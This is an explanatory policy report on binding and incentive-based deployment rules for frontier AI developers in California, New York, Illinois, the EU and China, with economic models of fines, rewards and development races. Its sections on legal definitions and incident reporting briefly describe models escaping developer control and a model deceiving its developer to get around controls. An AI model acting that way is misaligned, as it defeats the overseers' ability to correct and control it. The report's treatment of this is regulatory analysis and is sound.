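# Binding and Incentive-Based Deployment Requirements for AI Developers

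## What deployment requirements ask and what makes them binding

A deployment requirement is a condition on releasing an AI model or keeping it in service. It can be as light as publishing a web page that lists the model's intended uses, or as heavy as getting a regulator's approval before any customer may use the model. Governments can set two main kinds of requirement. A binding requirement is written into law for every developer above a certain size, with penalties for breaches. Under an incentive-based requirement, the government offers a benefit, such as a tax credit, a public contract or some protection from lawsuits, to developers that choose to meet the condition. Companies also make public promises about safety that carry neither a legal penalty nor a reward.

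These requirements concern the few developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on the safety of those models. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a split between a federal administration that favours voluntary safeguards and several states that are passing binding laws. California, New York and Illinois have the main state laws, and Connecticut has a narrower one. The European Union has the AI Act.

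### The legal definitions

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording, so one set of definitions applies to all three. The Californian act, reproduced in the online archive of AI law AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition excludes giving the model to an outside tester and the company's own use of it. Excluding internal use leaves a real gap, because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside its developer's offices can do damage before any customer uses it. The act addresses internal use separately, by requiring large developers to explain how they manage its risks and to send a state office a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

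A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Both lines are proxies that give a company a fair idea in advance of whether the law covers it, but neither measures danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill. In his veto message, quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.

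Catastrophic risk has the most elaborate definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
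- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, thousands of small frauds do not add up to a single incident, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The EU's rules are broader and, as CSIS notes, also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

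### What a requirement can demand

Disclosure is the least a government can demand. The Californian act requires every frontier developer to publish a short report before or at release. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that truthfully reports no outside involvement has complied. Disclosure changes a company's behavior only if somebody reads the report and reacts, whether a customer, a journalist, a regulator or an employee who knows the report is wrong.

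A duty to follow one's own published plan is more demanding. The three states call this plan a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it then applies. A large developer that departs from its framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can commit to very little by keeping it vague. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

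With an outside check, someone other than the company judges whether it has complied. The check can be an audit, which establishes whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires, or an evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require an independent audit, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a little weaker than that suggests. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor can record deviations and recommend improvements but cannot hold up a release, so the developer does not have to pass the audit.

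The strongest requirement is that developers get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. No American law requires this for frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would do so, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. One clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires registration rather than permission. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing that lists their name, addresses, owners and contact persons. Illinois has copied this registration requirement.

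In the United States, fewer laws impose the more demanding requirements. All three states require developers to make disclosures and follow a framework, one requires an audit, and a requirement to get permission has only been proposed in a bill. CSIS found the same pattern across the state bills it compared. The most restrictive failed, and the ones that passed mostly mirrored what leading companies already did.

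### What makes a developer comply

A company's reason for doing what the government wants depends on a separate choice, which also has four options.

If the government settles for a promise, a company that breaks it risks embarrassment, the loss of some customers and perhaps a harsher law later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list the ways promises can fail. Companies may decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of what they promised, or carry it out in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Often nobody is responsible for checking. The same paper acknowledges that promises have some advantages, because they let companies try different methods and keep one approach across countries with different laws.

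A developer offered a reward compares the benefit with the cost of meeting the condition and can decline, so the most reckless developers may never apply.

Under liability law, people harmed by a model can sue the company, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to take care beforehand. The state AI laws add to the duties in existing law and do not limit existing remedies, but New York and Illinois both rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their AI acts. An injured person there would have to sue under existing law, such as the law of negligence.

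The last mechanism is a legal duty with a penalty, which applies even if the company wants no benefit and no one has been harmed. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue to collect.

How much a requirement demands therefore doesn't determine whether it is binding. California's act is binding but mostly demands paperwork. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors and oversight by a board committee but is not legally binding. President Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

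### One demand, secured four ways

Suppose a government wants an outside audit of every frontier model before release.

A deployment requirement could ask for a promise. The Accord comes close to this, although Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Companies' 2023 commitments to the White House included a related check, external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.

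It could reward developers for being audited by making the audit report a condition for selling to federal agencies, claiming a tax credit, or entering a safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from some liability). A developer that didn't want the benefit could still release its model unaudited.

A legislature could rely on liability instead of requiring audits by statute. After an accident, the victims' lawyers would ask why the company had released the model without an independent check. A developer that expects this question may buy an audit before release, or its insurer may insist on one.

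A government could also prohibit developers from releasing a model without an audit and fine those that do. None of the three states has passed such a law. Illinois comes closest, but its audits are annual and not tied to releases. A model released the week after one audit could be in use for most of a year before an auditor next examines the company.

Governments can combine these methods, and a demand can move from one to another over time. Leading companies first published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily. California's legislators acknowledged this in the preamble to their act, found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, and made the practice mandatory.

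### Why developers may do less than the public would want

The usual economic argument is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer, and that the developer could not pay for all of it even if a court ordered it to. A company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would need two years of revenue to cover the smallest property loss that California counts as catastrophic.

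Suppose, for example, that an audit delays a release and costs the developer $6 million in lost sales. It also cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, an expected saving of $10 million. The audit is worthwhile for the public, especially since some of the lost sales go to another company. But if the developer expects to bear only a quarter of the damage, the audit is worth only $2.5 million to it, so it will skip the audit.

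Competition makes this worse. Each developer might prefer that they all wait for an audit rather than that none do, but each still gains by releasing while its rivals wait. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that advocates of regulation complain that the companies press ahead regardless. A company might fairly reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival.

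Developers still have reasons to take some precautions voluntarily. A disaster would be ruinous for the company behind it, and the leading firms published safety frameworks before any law required them to. Delay also harms the public, because useful products arrive later. CGTN (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks calling "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. The size of the gap between private and public interest is an empirical question, but it is probably widest for precautions that are slow, expensive and invisible to customers.

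### Three tests for a requirement

Whether a requirement changes behaviour depends on what the developer would have done anyway, which is hard to establish. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, some months after making a commitment, whether it led them to act differently. The same doubt applies to binding law. If the leading developers already had frameworks, California's duty to publish one can matter only for developers that lagged behind and for any company that would otherwise have dropped or ignored its own.

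A requirement that works for five companies in one country may fail for fifty companies in twenty countries. Disclosure scales easily. DLA Piper (2026) observes that state transparency rules can have national effects because anyone can read what the companies publish. Audits are harder to scale because each new developer adds to the number of competent auditors needed.

Legal force does not guarantee that a requirement will last. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term. The voluntary commitments from the same year stayed formally in place, as Wang and colleagues note. However, a commitment can remain formally in place even if no company follows it.

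### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

CSIS covers most of the events up to June 2026.

- July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; Wang and colleagues count eight more in September.
- October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on sharing safety test results.
- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
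- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 27 March 2026 for the signing of its final version and 1 January 2027 for its start.
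- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand, and the White House considers government review before release.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
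- June 2026: President Trump signs an order under which companies may give the government early access to models, on a voluntary basis.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts its law, with registration from January 2027 and the framework and audit duties from January 2028.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- December 2026: Three frontier AI bills are before Congress, and the White House gives developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

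## When complying pays: fines, rewards and competition

A government that wants developers to take more care than they otherwise would has to make complying in their interest. The economics of crime addresses how large a fine or reward this takes. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice, in which people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. The theory does not need to assume that offenders differ in character from other people, and Becker meant it to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery.

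To apply this to a deployment requirement, let G be what a developer gains by skipping the requirement, meaning the cost it saves plus the revenue it earns by releasing earlier. Let p be the probability that a regulator detects the breach and makes a penalty stick. The developer then pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as customers who leave. Skipping brings in G and costs p × (F + L) on average, so complying pays when

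p × (F + L) ≥ G

If a government instead pays a reward R to developers that comply, and only to those, complying pays when

R ≥ G

A government that offers rewards still has to pay for checks, because a developer could claim the reward, skip the requirement and keep the money unless it is caught. The condition for compliance then becomes p × (R + F + L) ≥ G, where p is the chance of detection, R is the reward, F is the fine, L is the developer's other losses if caught and G is its gain from skipping the requirement. With no fine, no other losses and an even chance of detection, the reward has to be at least twice G.

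In the formula, doubling the probability of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. A legislature can raise fines with one vote, while better detection takes staff and access. But Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. Detection is also the weak point when fines are already large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to India's data-protection law, using illustrative figures. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a penalty costs it 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputation. Complying pays once the probability of a penalty exceeds about 3%, so the incentive to comply depends on whether the regulator has the resources to reach even that level.

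### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and would gain $50 million by skipping an audit before release. In this example, p is 0.5 and other losses are zero for now.

A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, costs this developer $500,000 on average. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the developer would still come out $49 million ahead. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which deters the developer if the probability of detection, p, exceeds 50/600, or about 8%. To offset the gain from not complying, a reward for a verified audit would have to be worth $50 million.

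Now suppose the stakes of being early rise and G grows tenfold, while turnover stays the same.

| | G = $50 million | G = $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $1 million | Never deters | Never deters |
| Fine of 3% of turnover ($600 million) | Deters if p is above about 8% | Deters if p is above about 83% |
| Smallest fine that deters at p = 0.5 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Smallest reward that works | $50 million | $500 million |

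At p = 0.5, the turnover-based fine no longer deters the developer, because it costs $300 million on average and the developer gains $500 million. If turnover also grew tenfold, the fine would rise to $6 billion and would deter the developer again. The main attraction of a percentage is that the legislature doesn't have to amend the statute each time the companies grow.

But a fine based on turnover doesn't depend on G, the gain that tempts the developer. A young company with a turnover of $600 million and the same $50 million to gain would face a fine of $18 million, which can never deter it. Such cases are plausible in AI, where much of a company's value may depend on models it hasn't sold yet. A legislature can cover them by setting the maximum fine at a percentage of turnover or a large fixed sum, whichever is higher.

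When p is 0.5, the $1 million fine deters the developer if a penalty also costs it $99 million in lost business. The fine also deters if a court treats the breach as a hundred separate violations, each fined $1 million.

Fines and rewards differ most in who pays. If a fine works, developers comply and the government rarely collects it, but the government has to pay a reward every time a developer complies to earn it. Paying six such developers for one audit each would cost $300 million at the lower G and $3 billion at the higher. The government also has to guess G, and a wrong guess matters more for rewards. It loses little by setting a fine too high, as long as the regulator makes few mistakes, but a reward set too high wastes public money and one set too low doesn't get developers to comply.

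*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in a fuller model, where one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses and all of them can invest in making it safer. Fines and audits raise safety without a subsidy but cut profits, and a very strict standard might drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model fits everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, better than the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

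### Joining a scheme and obeying it

Under an optional scheme, such as a safe harbour, a developer decides whether to join and then whether to obey its rules. The same fine affects both decisions, and it can push them in opposite directions.

Suppose membership is worth $80 million to the hypothetical developer, and obeying the rules still costs it $50 million. Suppose also that the regulator has a 50% chance of fining a member that cheats and a 2% chance of mistakenly fining one that complies.

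Obeying beats cheating if the extra risk of a fine outweighs the $50 million:

(0.5 − 0.02) × F ≥ $50 million, so F must be at least about $104 million.

Joining honestly beats staying out if something is left of the $80 million after the cost of the rules and the risk of a wrongful fine:

$80 million − $50 million − 0.02 × F ≥ 0, so F can be at most $1.5 billion.

Any fine between those two figures attracts the developer and deters it from cheating. But if the regulator catches only 10% of cheats and wrongly fines 5% of honest members, the fine has to be at least $1 billion to deter cheating and at most $600 million to attract honest members. No fine can do both, but better checking would solve the problem.

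A developer can't opt out of a binding requirement unless it leaves the jurisdiction. A government can also make a voluntary scheme very hard to refuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the huge stocks of advanced chips needed for frontier training. Frontier developers couldn't do without those chips, so in practice they would have to join.

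### How a race raises the gain from skipping

Part of G is business taken from competitors, so G depends on how many competitors there are and how much each minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

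Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

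Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind must cut safety to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk too, although they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

A law that binds every developer does not remove this part of G, because a developer that secretly skips an audit can still take its rivals' customers. The penalty therefore has to outweigh this gain, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing when one company's extra sales are another's losses. The law does help honest developers, because they no longer lose business to rivals that can lawfully skip the audit. It also gives them a reason to report cheats, which may raise p.

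Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the competitive pressure with illustrative numbers. In the model, three labs take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk of catastrophe) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 7.5 of which are due to the contest for the prize. As a result, the racing labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule.

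These figures shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from someone else's scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed pace. For deployment requirements, the direction of two results matters more than the exact numbers. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets a fraction of the benefit of a common rule. When a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no speed limit, may lower risk through its audits but will not slow the race.

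Fear of disaster can sometimes restrain competitors without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A fairly weak requirement might do the most good in this middle range, because it would only have to change those expectations.

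Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. The 2013 model found that information adds to the danger because its teams choose their safety level only once, so news of a close rival mostly tempts the leader to cut safety. In the newer model, two firms keep watching each other, and each knows that if it speeds up, the other will respond. Real developers release one AI system after another, which is closer to the newer model. That is an argument for reporting on AI systems in internal use, though the summaries California requires go to a state office and not to competitors.

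### Sanctions, rewards and pledges in a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of an AI race that computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have used to compare policy tools. Two teams develop AI over many rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe team pays a cost in every round and advances one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances faster, for example 1.5 steps, but if it wins it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

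At a speed of 1.5, the results fall into three zones. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the teams as a group do better by being unsafe, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. Above 78%, unsafe teams lose so often that safety spreads without help. A dilemma exists only between those figures, where the group would do better if everyone were safe but unsafe teams still take over.

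*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones, but lose some of their own speed by doing so. In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did, and they could help even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more. In the low-risk zone, however, effective sanctions suppressed risk-taking that benefited the group, while rewards did not. The paper therefore recommends sanctions where the risk is known to be high, and rewards where the level of risk is still unknown.

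A year later, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added the option for two teams to pledge before the race to act safely. If one then cheats, the other team or an outside institution slows it down. Teams that refuse to pledge can take risks without punishment. This arrangement did well in all three zones. Where the danger was low, teams declined to pledge and took risks, while pledged teams that punished cheating prevailed across much of the dilemma zone. When punishment was inefficient, though, some teams pledged and then cheated.

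This result gives little support to voluntary commitments like those AI companies have made to the White House. The pledges in the model carry a sanction, so they are closer to a contract with a penalty clause than to a public promise.

The warning about over-regulation also rests on narrow assumptions. In these models, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, and "better for the group" means better for the teams. If a disaster would also kill bystanders, the zone in which society should welcome unsafe development shrinks and may disappear. However, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that many severe AI risks may fall first on developers and their users, which would give companies more reason to be careful than owners of other dangerous technologies have. It also notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, whereas several AI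 companies might prosper side by side. A smaller prize for coming first would mean a smaller G.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) raises a different doubt. In the experiment, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more, but they built up a risk of a setback, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants facing the 90% cap chose unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%. Participants responded more to their rivals, choosing unsafe moves more often after the other player had done so, and they also tended to choose them more often when they were behind.

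The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, and a company with lawyers and a board may decide less emotionally than a volunteer in a game. Still, if managers react more to competitors than to expected losses, a larger fine will increase compliance less than the inequality implies, and visible proof that rivals are complying might work better.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The worked example set p at 0.5, but nobody knows the real figure for frontier AI. p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of learning about a breach, a 50% chance of proving it and a 30% chance of pursuing the case to a fine. Then p is 7.5%, and even the $600 million fine has an expected value of only $45 million, just too little to deter a $50 million gain. The chance of proving a breach is particularly uncertain. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model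 of penalties and human oversight of AI, notes that no benchmark or certified procedure measures the probability that an AI error can be proved in court.

The inequality also assumes that the company can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owes more than it has, because a court can't collect the difference. Suppose that skipping a precaution gains a developer $50 million but adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the developer is worth $4 billion, skipping the precaution adds at most $40 million to its expected loss, which is less than it gains. Raising the damages wouldn't change this. Insurance can help by adding the insurer's money, but only up to the policy's limit.

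Money cannot repair the worst harms. After mass deaths, or the escape of a model that nobody can recall, there may be no victims left to compensate, no solvent defendant or no working court. A penalty that depends on the harm comes too late in these cases, so the law has to penalise developers for skipping precautions, before any harm occurs. A regulator can establish that an audit is missing far more easily than it can prove what caused a catastrophe, and the company still exists to pay the fine.

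Unlike a fine, an order that keeps an unaudited model off the market takes away the early revenue that makes skipping the audit attractive. If $40 million of the hypothetical developer's $50 million gain comes from releasing sooner, a reliable block on release reduces the gain from skipping the audit to $10 million. If p is 0.5, a $20 million fine is then enough to offset that gain.

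## How binding laws work: thresholds, duties, checks and penalties

The binding laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let developers release a model without prior approval, but attach duties to the release and punish developers that neglect them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a single regulatory template. The three differ mainly in their deadlines, their fines and the audit that Illinois added. The EU covers more models and gives its regulator much stronger powers. China requires something close to prior approval, although its tests mostly concern the content chatbots produce.

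### Who has to comply

The state laws apply above 10^26 computing operations, and most of their heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's act originally had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version adopts California's definition. The act can also apply to companies based outside New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which would include a Californian company's model with customers in Manhattan.

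The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models on the EU market some basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue test. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from that amount of training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

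Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties under the three state laws but the full set of duties in the EU. If it trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer in California, but not a large one. It then has to publish a basic release report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework, even if its model is as dangerous as the big companies' models.

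Any numerical threshold in a statute will become outdated as training methods improve. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself. The preamble to the Californian act, in AGORA, states that smaller developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

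### What developers must do

In California, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The act doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk or name a test that models must pass, so two developers with identical models could set different limits and both comply.

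A vague framework is hard to breach, so the ban on materially false or misleading statements may matter more. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, and what a large one says about following its framework. A company that announced reassuring test results when its tests had found something alarming couldn't defend itself by pointing to loose wording in its framework. A developer could defend a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may also redact parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

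Developers must report incidents to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report most other near misses.

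The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. Providers must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how low the remaining risk has to be.

### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to supply that detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, but its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

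Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines has the same obligations under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signatories gain a predictable method of proving compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept and commits not to proceed with a model that exceeds them. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. By the time of release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must normally also use outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The chapter turns the Act's "without undue delay"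 into deadlines for first incident reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

As in California, the company proposes its own limits. In the EU, however, a regulator receives the detailed reasoning and can reject it.

### Who checks

No outsider routinely checks whether a Californian developer follows its framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. Californians cannot obtain these under the public-records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. To bring a case, the attorney general relies largely on what companies publish, employees who come forward and accidents that become public. Breaches therefore seem unlikely to be detected, at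 least when they leave no visible trace.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent to Illinois's audit in Californian or New York law, which settles a point on which press accounts conflict. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

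The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026, a panel advising Governor Newsom suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead. Two laws that California passed in September regulate who may audit but don't require any developer to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

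The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model for that evaluation, so it doesn't have to rely on an auditor.

### Who can stop a release, and what a breach costs

The four laws differ most on enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
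|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | No fixed sum |
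| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Evaluation by the Commission |
| Safety approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | None | None | None | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

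Under these acts, a state attorney general can't take a model off the market just because they conclude it is dangerous. They have to find a breach, such as a missing report or a broken promise in the framework, and sue for a sum that a large developer would hardly notice. The European maximum of $600 million is a serious threat to the hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion and $50 million to gain from skipping a requirement. But the EU's formula is weak against a young company with little turnover, because the fixed alternative of €15 million is too small to outweigh a $50 million gain.

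Daily fines would avoid part of this problem, because they grow as long as a company refuses to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system after an incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, the fines would exceed the hypothetical developer's $50 million gain within three days.

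### China's filing system

China checks models before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any popular chatbot. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there run their own tests before the file goes to the national office. The filing works as approval in practice, though not formally, because a company can't lawfully launch without completing it.

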